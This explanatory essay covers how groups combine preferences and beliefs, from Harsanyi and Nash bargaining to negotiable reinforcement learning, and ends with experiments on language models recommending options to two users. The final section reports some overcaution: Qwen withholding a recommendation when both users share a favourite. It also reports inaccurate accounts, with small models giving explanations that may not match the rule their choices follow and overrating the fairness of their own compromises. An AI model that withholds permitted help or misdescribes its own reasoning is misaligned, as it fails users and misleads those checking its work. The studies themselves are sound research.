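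The formula also ignores whether people end up equal. If A and B were offered a coin toss in which either both got tickets or neither did, each would again have an expected utility of 0.5. The score would still be 1.25, even though this toss always leaves them equal and the toss for a single ticket never does. Mongin and Pivato explain that equality of prospects and equality of results can conflict. A formula that Gajdos and Kandil proposed in 2008, which averages the lowest utility and the sum, illustrates this. If we apply it to expected utilities, both tosses score 0.75 and giving the ticket to A scores 0.5. If we apply it to each possible result and then take the expected score, the toss in which both or neither get tickets still scores 0.75, but the toss for a single ticket scores 0.5, the same as giving it to A.

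### When both agree because they disagree

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, as people do at roulette. People betting on a horse race each judge the probabilities for themselves. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that someone whose choices are consistent enough still acts as if maximising expected utility, using these personal probabilities.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, since the loser dies. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. Both therefore prefer to fight, and the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too.

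But whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4. A group that gives the gentlemen equal weight therefore prefers no duel, whatever it believes about their chances. A group would prefer a duel only if it gave one gentleman more than five times the other's weight and was confident that he would win.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this kind of conflict arises generally when a group combines beliefs and values separately, and Philippe Mongin proved a similar theorem in Savage's framework in 1995. When people differ in both beliefs and values, a group that has its own probabilities and utilities and always respects the Pareto condition must, in general, have a dictator.

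Adding the two gentlemen's expected utilities, each calculated from his own beliefs, shows why. This sum respects the Pareto condition, and it favours the duel by 0.20 to 0. But if the first gentleman wins, the sum multiplies his utility by 0.85 and the other's by 0.15. If the second wins, the weights are reversed. The group therefore gives more weight to whichever gentleman wins, and a single set of group utilities can't do this. The relative weights stay the same only if the two have the same beliefs or if one of them has no weight, which makes the other a dictator.

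The group can avoid the impossibility by ignoring some unanimous preferences, or by letting the weights change.

### Ignoring agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that the gentlemen's agreement to duel gives society no reason to favour the duel, because the two men can't both be right about their chances. They don't claim that the duel is necessarily wrong. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, the group must be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probability of every result.

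Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group which follows expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. Surprisingly, the condition determines the probabilities too. The proof begins with an event that everyone considers 50% likely, such as rain tomorrow. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if it rains and getting it if it doesn't, so the group must be too, which means it also considers rain 50% likely. Dividing events into smaller ones extends this result to other probabilities.

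For the duel, averaging the beliefs gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning, and averaging the utilities gives the duel a value of −2, so the group rejects it. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities. Two friends could rely mostly on the one who knows more about restaurants to judge how good the food will be, and still count their tastes equally.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can make a group ignore what its members know. For example, suppose exactly one of three restaurants, a, b and c, has a free table. The first friend knows that it isn't c, and the second knows that it isn't a. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is b, so the restricted condition requires the pair to give b a 50% chance too. But if they pool their information, they can be certain that it is b.

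This is a strong objection to averaging beliefs that rest on different evidence. The friends can avoid the problem by sharing what they know before they combine anything. The restricted condition is more reasonable for disagreements that remain afterwards.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest another test, under which a unanimous preference counts only if a single set of probabilities could justify it for everyone. The duel fails because each gentleman prefers it only if his chance of winning is more than five in six, and the two chances can't add up to more than one. The friends could still go to b under this test if they had different but compatible reasons for expecting to like it.

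Other proposals let the group remain undecided. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), the group keeps a range of weighted averages of its members' beliefs. In the duel, the group's estimate of the first gentleman's chance of winning could range from 15% to 85%. Research on weaker forms of unanimity includes *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), which considers people who leave some lotteries unranked.

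### A machine that changes the weights

The alternative is to keep the full Pareto condition and accept that the weights will change. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, examined this approach for a machine that acts for two people, called its principals, such as a household robot shared by a couple. The principals choose the machine's policy in advance. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

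*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gives a whole cake a utility of 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

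A Pareto-optimal policy always maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Once the robot has seen the cake, it must multiply each person's original weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it saw. The table shows the weighted score of each action when the original weights are equal and the new weights are scaled to add up to 1.

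| | Red cake | Green cake |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for Alice and Bob | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Whole cake to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 3 | 27 |

No fixed weights can give both people an expected 27. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot cuts every cake in half. If it is higher, Alice gets every cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Their beliefs must also differ enough to make a bet worthwhile. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the bet would give each an expected 18, and the robot would still cut the cake in half.

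The multiplication repeats with every observation. If Alice and Bob each make the same prediction about a second cake as they did about the first, and both cakes are red, the ratio of their weights becomes 81 to 1. Bob then has almost no influence over the robot's decisions, including those that have nothing to do with cake.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this with a simulated machine on a grid. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal had given those eight successes a probability of about 17%, so the first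 principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight immediately fell to zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much the losing principal could still expect to gain at each step. The second principal's expected gain fell sharply when the machine turned away from goal 2. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that losing principals may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell warn that the arrangement works only if both people keep to it after their bets are settled.

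The past also matters when people value the future differently. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that a machine can combine these people's aims consistently only if its rewards depend on history as well as the current situation.

### Whether the shift is fair

The best argument for changing the weights is that both principals want it at the start. If the robot kept the weights fixed, Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* also liked that principals benefit from supplying accurate beliefs, which discourages cheating. But Critch notes that people might still misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them.

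Another reviewer doubted that people would feel good about such a policy, since they often prefer a fair result to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The cake example supports this doubt. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while cutting the cake in half gives them 20 each. No single probability of red could make both people prefer the bet, so the bet fails the no-betting test for the same reason as the duel.

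This seems fair enough between two adults who understand the bet and can bear to lose, just as it does when people bet on football matches. It is much harder to defend as a general policy for a shared machine, because someone who predicts badly loses influence over decisions about what they value. Bob's wishes about which room the robot cleans first should not count less because he was wrong about the colour of a cake. A person who wrongly thinks something is impossible can even lose all influence permanently. Alice and Bob could avoid this by betting a fixed sum of money on the colour and telling the robot to keep their weights equal.

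## Bargaining solutions and what happens without agreement

Alice and Bob share a robot, but either could stop sharing it. Any joint arrangement therefore has to leave each of them at least as well off as they would be without the other. Bargaining theory includes this minimum in the problem, whereas the sum rule and the maximin rule ignore it.

### Gains from an agreement

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives the example of two people who can swap goods but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. If they can't agree, each keeps what he has. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. With the values Nash assigns to the goods, Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, so he gains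 5.

A *bargaining problem* consists of a set of feasible utility pairs, one for each possible agreement, and a *disagreement point*, the pair of utilities the two people get if they don't agree. The utilities come from each person's choices between lotteries. The two can also agree on a lottery, so any average of two feasible pairs is feasible too. A person's *gain* from an agreement is their utility from it minus their utility from disagreement.

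There are three well-known solutions:

- The *Nash solution* chooses the agreement with the highest product of the two gains.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, first finds the largest gain each person could get without making the other worse off than under disagreement. It then gives both people the same fraction of their largest gain, and makes that fraction as high as possible.
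- The *egalitarian solution* gives both people the same gain and makes it as large as possible. It belongs to a family that Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied, in which the two gains always have a fixed ratio.

The Nash solution and the sum rule assign Bill's ball differently. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so the sum rule would leave it with Bill. The Nash solution gives it to Jack, because this lowers Bill's gain from 14 to 12 but raises Jack's from 4 to 5, which increases the product of their gains from 56 to 60.

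### Dividing a cake

Suppose two people divide a cake and get nothing if they disagree. The first person's utility from a share *x* is *x*. The second person gets the rest and has utility √(1 − *x*), so each extra bite adds less utility than the one before. The second person is therefore cautious about risk, and would prefer half the cake for certain to an even chance of getting all or none of it.

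| Rule | First person's share | Share after doubling the second person's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Sum rule | 0.75 | 0 |

To find the Nash solution, we can start from equal shares and move one hundredth of the cake to the first person. This raises the first person's utility by 2% and lowers the second's by about 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. Moving more cake keeps raising the product until the percentage gain equals the percentage loss, which happens when the first person has two-thirds of the cake.

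Each person's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both require *x* = √(1 − *x*), which makes *x* about 0.618. The sum rule gives the first person three-quarters, because beyond that the second person loses more from each further slice than the first gains.

Doubling the second person's utilities doesn't change that person's choices between lotteries. It doesn't change percentages or fractions either, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay the same. The egalitarian solution now requires *x* = 2√(1 − *x*) and gives the second person less cake, because each slice seems to do that person more good. For the same reason, the sum rule gives the second person the whole cake. The egalitarian solution, like the sum rule, therefore needs a common scale for the two people's utilities.

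The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't require a common scale for the two people's utilities, but they give the second person less than half the cake because that person is cautious about risk, even though dividing a cake involves no risk. Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi also applies here, because choices between lotteries may not measure how much someone enjoys cake.

### Nash's proof

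Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

1. *Pareto efficiency*, as before.
2. *Symmetry.* If exchanging the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal gains.
3. *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a number to all of them, doesn't change the agreement.
4. *Contraction independence.* If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

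We can follow the proof with the cake. The product of the utilities is highest when the first person's is 0.667 and the second's is 0.577. Scale invariance lets us divide each person's utilities by that person's number, so that this agreement gives each person 1.

No agreement can now give the two people a total above 2. If one did, they could hold a lottery that gives it a small chance and otherwise selects the agreement that gives them 1 each. This lottery would raise the product above 1, but 1 is the highest possible product.

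We can enlarge this problem to one that contains all the original feasible pairs, has no total above 2, and stays the same when we exchange the two people. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution to the larger problem must give each person 1. That agreement is also available in the original problem, so by contraction independence it is the solution there too.

After the rescaling in the proof, the Nash solution has the highest total and also gives both people equal gains. In effect, it uses the scale on which the sum rule and the egalitarian solution agree.

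### One restaurant opens and another closes

Most of the disagreement between Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's concerns contraction independence. Suppose two friends get 0 from staying at home and the following utilities from five restaurants:

| | a | b | c | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Second friend | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

At first, only a, b and c are open. Exchanging the friends leaves the problem unchanged, so all three solutions pick b.

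Then x opens. The Nash solution switches to x, because 3 × 6 is more than 4 × 4. The first friend's utility falls from 4 to 3, even though every earlier option is still available and the most either friend could get is still 6. This violates Kalai and Smorodinsky's *monotonicity* condition, which requires that neither person end up worse off when new agreements become possible and each person's highest possible gain stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions still pick b.

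Now y opens as well. If we halve the second friend's utilities, the problem becomes symmetric, with a giving the two friends 6 and 0 and y giving them 0 and 6. An efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution must therefore pick either x or a coin toss between a and y, which both friends like as much as x. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both do this.

If y closes again, contraction independence requires the friends to stay with x. But monotonicity requires the first friend to get at least 4 when a, b, c and x are open, and x gives that friend only 3. So no solution can meet both conditions and also be efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant.

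| Solution | Scale invariance | Contraction independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes |

Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that each of these two solutions is the only efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant one that meets a further condition, which is different for each solution.

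Nash defended contraction independence by arguing that if two rational people think x is fair when y is available, they should be willing to agree in advance not to consider y. This is a good argument about consistency but less convincing about fairness. When y is available, the second friend makes a large concession by accepting x. Without y, x is as good as anything the second friend could get, and only the first friend concedes anything.

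### Whether the product of gains is fair

Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, accepts that contraction independence isn't a compelling requirement for a fair arbitrator, but defends the Nash solution in another way. Suppose a, b, c and x are available, and each of the second friend's points is worth 0.7 of one of the first friend's. On a common scale, b gives the first friend 4 and the second 2.8, while x gives them 3 and 4.2. The better-off friend gets more under x than under b (4.2 rather than 4), and so does the worse-off friend (3 rather than 2.8). Someone who didn't care which friend got which amount would therefore choose x.

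The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still picks b, because it doesn't depend on the scale. The Nash solution can't produce this mistake, because swapping two numbers doesn't change their product. Mariotti proves that no other scale-invariant solution always avoids the mistake. This is a good reason to prefer the Nash solution when comparisons between people make sense but nobody knows the right scale. Friends who know roughly how their utilities compare can use that knowledge directly.

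It is still unclear what the product of two utilities means. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, suggest thinking of a mediator who can propose one agreement and doesn't know what each side will accept. If the mediator thinks one side will accept with probability 0.8 and the other, independently, with probability 0.5, the chance of success is their product, 0.4. The best proposal is the one with the highest product. This explains the multiplication, but a proposal that both sides are likely to accept isn't necessarily fair.

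Bastianello and LiCalzi also give an example that counts against the Nash solution. Two people who don't mind risk and can't pay each other bargain over a prize worth 1 euro to the first and 1,000 euros to the second. The Nash solution treats them as if the prize were worth 1 euro to both, so each gets an even chance of winning it. If we compare their gains in euros, the sum rule gives the prize to the second person, and the egalitarian solution gives the first person a 99.9% chance of it. None of these results is obviously fair, but the Nash solution ignores a difference in value that most people would consider.

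### Why rankings are not enough for dividing a cake

Squaring the second person's utility for cake gives 1 − *x*. That person still ranks any two shares the same way, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions now both divide the cake equally. Zhang and Zhang (2008), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, use a similar example to show that neither solution depends on rankings alone.

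Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that no utility-based solution for two people can at once be efficient, give both people more than they would get from disagreement, and stay the same whenever we renumber the utilities in a way that preserves their order (as stated in de Clippel, 2009, *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*).

A short proof uses a cake for which the two people's utilities are *x* and 1 − *x*. We replace the first person's utilities *u* with *u*², and the second person's utilities *v* with 1 − (1 − *v*)². Both changes preserve each person's ranking of the divisions and keep 0 and 1 fixed. A division with utilities *x* and 1 − *x* now has utilities *x*² and 1 − *x*². These also add up to 1, so the set of feasible pairs is unchanged, and the solution must be the same pair. But every division has moved to a new pair, except the two in which one person gets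 the whole cake. Only those two can be the solution, and each leaves one person with no gain.

This can't happen with a finite list of restaurants. If a friend ranks five restaurants, the third stays third however we renumber the utilities, so a rule can use its place in the ranking. The possible shares of a cake have no third place, because there is always another share between any two. Fallback bargaining counts places, so it can find a compromise between two rankings of restaurants but needs extra information, such as weights, to choose a level of tax.

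Shapley also found that the impossibility is specific to two people, since solutions based only on order exist for three. Two people can avoid it by using other facts about the options. For example, they can cut the cake in half because they can see how large each piece is. De Clippel criticizes Nash's model for discarding such facts. In one of his examples, dividing sums of money and dividing four apples and four bananas produce the same set of utility pairs, so they are the same problem in Nash's model. De Clippel also points out that preferences between lotteries are rankings. If we know how both people rank every lottery, and not just every share of the cake, we can calculate the Nash solution without measuring how strongly anyone feels.

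Zhang and Zhang use the logical connections between demands, so two people need only rank their demands and know which ones conflict. In their example, a husband wants a new car most and then a holiday at home. His wife wants a holiday overseas most, then a new kitchen, and lastly to avoid a loan. They can't take two holidays, and they can afford both the car and the overseas holiday only with a loan. If they go down their lists together, they can each have their first wish, but they have to take out the loan, which goes against the wife's lowest-ranked demand.

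### Who can better afford to walk away

Changing the disagreement point can change the result even when no one's opinion of the options changes. For example, suppose the friends who rated restaurants A to E must choose one without a lottery, and their ratings measure utility.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second friend's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
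| Product of gains if disagreement is worth 0 to both | 0 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Product if it is worth 3 to the second friend | 0 | – | 6 | 4 | – |

If an evening at home is worth 0 to both friends, D has the largest product of gains. Suppose instead that it is worth 3 to the second friend, who has a good book to read, and still 0 to the first. The second friend then won't agree to B or E and gains only 1 from D, so C now has the largest product, and the first friend's rating falls from 4 to 1. Allowing lotteries makes the change more gradual, as the Nash solution then gives C a 27% chance in the first case and a 57% chance in the second, with D otherwise.

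van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, observe that all the major solutions respond in this direction. If disagreement becomes better for one person, the result never moves against that person. The negotiation guide *Getting to Yes* therefore advises people to improve their best alternative to an agreement before they start bargaining.

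This is good advice for a negotiator, but it doesn't follow that a fair rule should give more to the person with the better alternative. The case for such a rule is strongest when people are entitled to what they would have without an agreement. Bill and Jack each own their goods, so it seems fair that they share only what the swap adds. The case is weaker when the alternative reflects wealth or luck, because the rule then gives more to someone who already has more.

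The Nash bargaining solution is weakest when one person can make disagreement worse for the other. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to both friends, but the second threatens to sulk all evening, which would lower its value to the first friend to −2. The product of gains is then 27 for C and 24 for D, so the threat secures C, the second friend's favourite. Nash's 1950 model excludes such cases by assuming that neither person can affect the other without their consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to cover threats. Including them makes the model more useful for predicting what people will agree to, but less suitable as a standard of fairness.

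Even without threats, people can disagree about what counts as a gain. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation between his side and a partner 2,000 times its size, whose lower ingredient prices could save $5 million. The smaller side would get about $2,500 if the saving were divided in proportion to size, and $2.5 million if it were divided equally. The larger company can say that its buying power produces the saving, while the smaller one can say that there would be no saving without its business. Nalebuff warns that each side will choose whichever perspective favours it.

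Sometimes it is unclear what will happen if two people don't agree. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, considers two roommates in the only available apartment in town. If they can't agree on rules for cleaning and music, they will still live together, but nobody can say in advance on what terms. Vartiainen proposes choosing the agreement and a worse reference outcome together, so as to maximize the product of each person's gain from the reference outcome to the agreement.

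This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on options nobody wants. If we apply his formula to the five restaurants without lotteries, it picks C, with A as the reference, because the gains are 1 and 5 and their product is 5. Both friends like A less than C, but if A closes, the best pair becomes D with E as the reference, with a product of 4, so the friends switch to D.

The friends could use the disagreement point only to rule out restaurants that either of them likes less than staying at home. The rational compromise does this with rankings. With ratings, if the second friend rated an evening at home 3, this would rule out B and E, and the friends would choose among A, C and D as if they both had to go out. The maximin rule would still pick D, and the sum rule C. This approach respects each friend's right to refuse, but a better book at home would no longer get the second friend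 a better restaurant, unless it made staying home more appealing to them than D.

### When the alternatives are private

The second friend could also claim to have a better book than they do. Van Damme and Lang study what happens when both people know how much each agreement is worth to the other, but each knows only their own value for disagreement.

In their example, two people must decide who gets a dollar that they can't divide. If they don't agree, each gets 25 cents. Suppose the first is cautious and likes 25 cents as much as a 40% chance of the dollar, while the second likes it as much as a 25% chance. If both know this, all three solutions give the first person a 57.5% chance of the dollar. Caution was a disadvantage in dividing the cake, but it helps here because it makes the certain 25 cents more attractive relative to a lottery.

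If attitudes to risk are private, however, the second person can also claim to be cautious. An efficient rule never leaves the two with 25 cents each, because both prefer an even chance of the dollar. Claiming to be cautious therefore carries no risk, and everyone would do it if it earned a better chance of the dollar, so the rule has to ignore such claims.

If the two people's alternatives are related, for example because one person usually has a good alternative when the other has a bad one, each person's report is some evidence about the other's alternative. Van Damme and Lang prove that this evidence doesn't help catch liars if every combination of disagreement values is possible and the efficient utility pairs lie on a straight line, as they do for the dollar. We can treat the two reports as moves in a game. With suitable scales, the utilities always add up to 1, so whatever one person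 wins, the other loses. Each person can guarantee a certain average result in such a game, and these guarantees also add up to 1, so neither can expect more than their guarantee, whatever their alternative is worth. If the rule also treats the two people alike, each can expect what a fair coin toss would give them.

When the efficient pairs don't lie on a straight line, exceptions are possible if each person has at least three possible types. Van Damme and Lang construct a rather artificial one, in which two of the types can have identical preferences and beliefs and differ only in name.

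A rule can also respond to people's claims if it sometimes ends in disagreement, because they then risk something by exaggerating. But after a disagreement, both people know of an agreement they would prefer and have good reason to resume negotiating. Van Damme and Lang therefore doubt that people would stick to such a rule. If people can pay each other and their disagreement values are unrelated, a rule that gives them equal expected gains must choose disagreement in every case except possibly the one in which both have their lowest value.

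Two friends choosing a restaurant may be unable to check each other's claims about how much they would enjoy staying home instead. They lose little by ignoring those claims if they choose a restaurant that both would certainly prefer to staying home. If no restaurant meets that condition, they can't be sure of reaching an agreement.

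## What language models do when two people ask for one choice

The two friends could instead describe their tastes to a chatbot and ask it where to eat. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to write replies from large amounts of text. The model has no fixed rule for combining people's preferences, but its answer can still match one rule and not another. For the ratings of restaurants A to E, recommending C matches the sum rule, while recommending D matches the maximin rule.

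Those ratings come from Du's August 2026 experiment, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

### Two users and five options

Du built 2,000 profiles, each with two users' ratings of five options. Half contain random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The other half come from MovieLens, a collection of real people's film ratings from half a star to five stars. Du paired people who had rated at least five of the same films and used each person only once.

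In 1,200 of the profiles, the sum and maximin rules pick different options. In another 400, the users share a favourite, which both rules pick. In the last 400, the users' favourites differ, but both rules still pick the same option.

Each model received every profile with three prompts, which produced 18,000 replies. The first prompt asked only for a joint recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two users' preferences, and to consult the user if different reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. The third let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked it to explain that approach briefly.

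An automated judge then classified the replies without information about the model or the purpose of the experiment. People checked a sample of 270 replies and agreed with the judge at least 98.5% of the time on the main questions. The table shows how often each model settled on one option.

| Profiles | Who decides how to combine the ratings | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
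| Rules disagree | Prompt doesn't say | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Rules disagree | User | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules disagree | Model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared favourite | User | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |
| Favourites differ, rules agree | User | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |

The first row is most relevant to friends who just want a restaurant. They would nearly always get a recommendation without first being asked how to weigh their ratings against each other.

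The next two rows are less surprising because the prompts more or less told the models what to do. But when the user kept the decision, the models still had to notice that different approaches gave different results. They almost always did, and they explained which approach led to which option before asking the user to choose.

When both people have the same favourite, there is nothing to trade off, so these profiles test whether that prompt simply made the models reluctant to recommend anything. GPT and Claude recommended the shared favourite almost every time, but Qwen made no recommendation in about one case in six.

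The right response is less clear in the last row. Suppose both friends rate one restaurant 6, and each rates their own favourite 10 and the other's favourite 0. The sum and maximin rules both pick the restaurant rated 6, but a coin toss between the favourites would not. So GPT was not necessarily wrong to hold back in 99% of these cases.

Consulting the user may also be less fair than it seems. Du's example labels the two sets of ratings "You" and "Other", so the request comes from one of the two people. If that person is the first friend, who prefers D to C, they can choose the maximin rule to get D. A model talking to both friends would have to help them agree on a rule. Du's experiment doesn't test this, because the model gives a single reply to a single user.

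### Which rule the choices matched

For profiles where the rules disagree, the table below shows how often a model that settled on one option picked the sum rule's winner. Nearly all its other choices were the maximin rule's winner.

| Model | Ratings | Prompt doesn't say who decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Random | 95.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Films | 55.6% | 58.3% |
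| Claude Sonnet 5 | Random | 43.9% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Films | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Random | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Films | 60.9% | 86.0% |

The choice of restaurant can depend on which chatbot the friends use. When given the ratings for restaurants A to E and allowed to decide, GPT and Qwen picked C, while Claude picked D.

How often a model picks the sum rule's winner can also depend on the kind of ratings. GPT nearly always picked it for random ratings, but only slightly more than half the time for film ratings. The film ratings differ from the random ones in both scale and pattern, so we can't tell which made the difference.

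When the prompt let the model decide, Claude and Qwen moved towards the sum rule for both random and film ratings. GPT moved away from it for random ratings and showed no clear change for film ratings. The prompt also asked for an explanation, which may have caused some of these changes.

Du also gave each model 250 of the random profiles and told it to apply first one rule and then the other. All 1,500 answers were correct, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why the models differed.

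Du then repeated identical prompts for 250 profiles to test whether the models would make the same choices again. GPT changed 8.0% of its choices, Qwen 10.0% and Claude 20.4%. If Claude had picked randomly between the two winners at its usual rates, about half of its choices would have changed, so the ratings clearly affect what it chooses. But a friend who disliked Claude's recommendation would have roughly a one in five chance of getting a different one by asking again. When Du described the same options as restaurants or trips, between 14% and 24% of choices changed. Du therefore treats the percentages in the table as each model's behaviour under particular conditions, not as a fixed policy.

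The experiment also assumes that the two people's ratings are comparable. For the random ratings, the prompt stated that the scale meant the same for both users. The film ratings may not be comparable, because MovieLens users rated films separately and not for a joint decision. If one user is a stricter judge, the maximin rule will tend to favour that user merely because their scores are lower. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may choose differently.

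### Carrying out a named rule

Earlier and smaller models often made mistakes even when told which rule to use. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested four models that can run on an ordinary computer. They generated random ratings of 5 to 50 options for 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people, including 321 pairs.

For each group, the prompt described one of four rules: sum, maximin, *most pleasure* or *approval voting*. Most pleasure picks the option with the highest rating from any one person, and approval voting picks the option with the most ratings above some threshold.

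Phi4, the largest model, gave a correct answer for 83% of the groups, Mistral for 73%, and Llama and Gemma for 56% each. An answer counted as correct if it included any of the tied winners, which may have helped Mistral because it tended to list too many options. Across the four models, accuracy was highest for most pleasure, at 82%, and lowest for maximin, at 58%. It was 62% for the sum rule.

Phi4 was nearly perfect with up to 80 ratings, and two friends choosing among five restaurants have only ten. With two people and 50 options, its accuracy was 74% when the prompt grouped the ratings by option and 59% when it grouped them by person. If two friends each type in their own ratings, the model receives them grouped by person, which is the less reliable format.

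Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi4's accuracy for these pairs to 93%. Asking for an explanation or replacing the anonymous options with film titles made little difference overall.

Du's perfect results suggest that newer models are much better at this, but those results cover only five options. Ordinary software can apply any of these rules without error, so the friends would do best to have the language model collect their ratings and a simpler program do the calculation.

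### Explanations that may not match the choice

If a model chooses the rule itself, the friends may not learn from its explanation which rule the choice follows. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four small models random ratings for 1,500 four-person groups. The models had to list their top ten options and explain the procedure in simple terms, but the prompt didn't name a rule.

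The researchers compared each list with the top ten options under several rules, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the highest places. With 25 options, random lists scored about 0.67. Llama's lists were closer to the sum rule, at 0.92, than to maximin, at 0.82. Gemma's lists were closest to the most-pleasure rule, at 0.95, against 0.91 for the sum rule.

Yet 74% of Gemma's explanations for these groups described averaging the ratings. Averaging ranks the options in the same order as the sum rule when everyone rates every option, so the explanations often seem to describe the wrong rule. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scores are close and the same option can do well under both rules.

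Other explanations were too vague to check. With 25 options, 76% of Llama's explanations referred to choosing popular items without defining "popular". With 75 options, Llama's explanations mentioned averaging more often, but three-quarters of them also referred to similarities between users or items. Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity 11% of the time with 25 options and 64% of the time with 75. A model that actually selects for diversity is doing more than applying the sum rule, even if it also averages the ratings.

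The labels in this study come from keyword matching, which agreed substantially, but not perfectly, with a manual check of 100 explanations. If a chatbot tells two friends that it chose the restaurant with the highest combined rating out of five, they can do a better check themselves by adding their two ratings for each restaurant and comparing the totals.

### Letting a model pick the rule

A system could also apply several rules and use a language model to choose between the results. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built one that works as follows:

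1. It applies six rules to a group's ratings. These include the four rules above, a majority rule and a rule in which people take turns choosing.
2. A language model predicts how people would judge each result. It gives five sets of scores for whether the recommendation is fair, whether the group will be satisfied and whether the group will agree on it.
3. The system averages the scores and recommends the result with the highest average.

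An earlier study collected 1,152 judgements from 288 people. The researchers trained the model on 890 of these, along with explanations written by a larger model, and kept the other 262 for testing. Without this training, a model's judgements could be far too generous. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the fairness of recommendations at 0.55 on average, while a version of Llama without the training gave 1.82 and hardly varied its scores. This is a reason to be wary of asking a chatbot whether its own compromise is fair.

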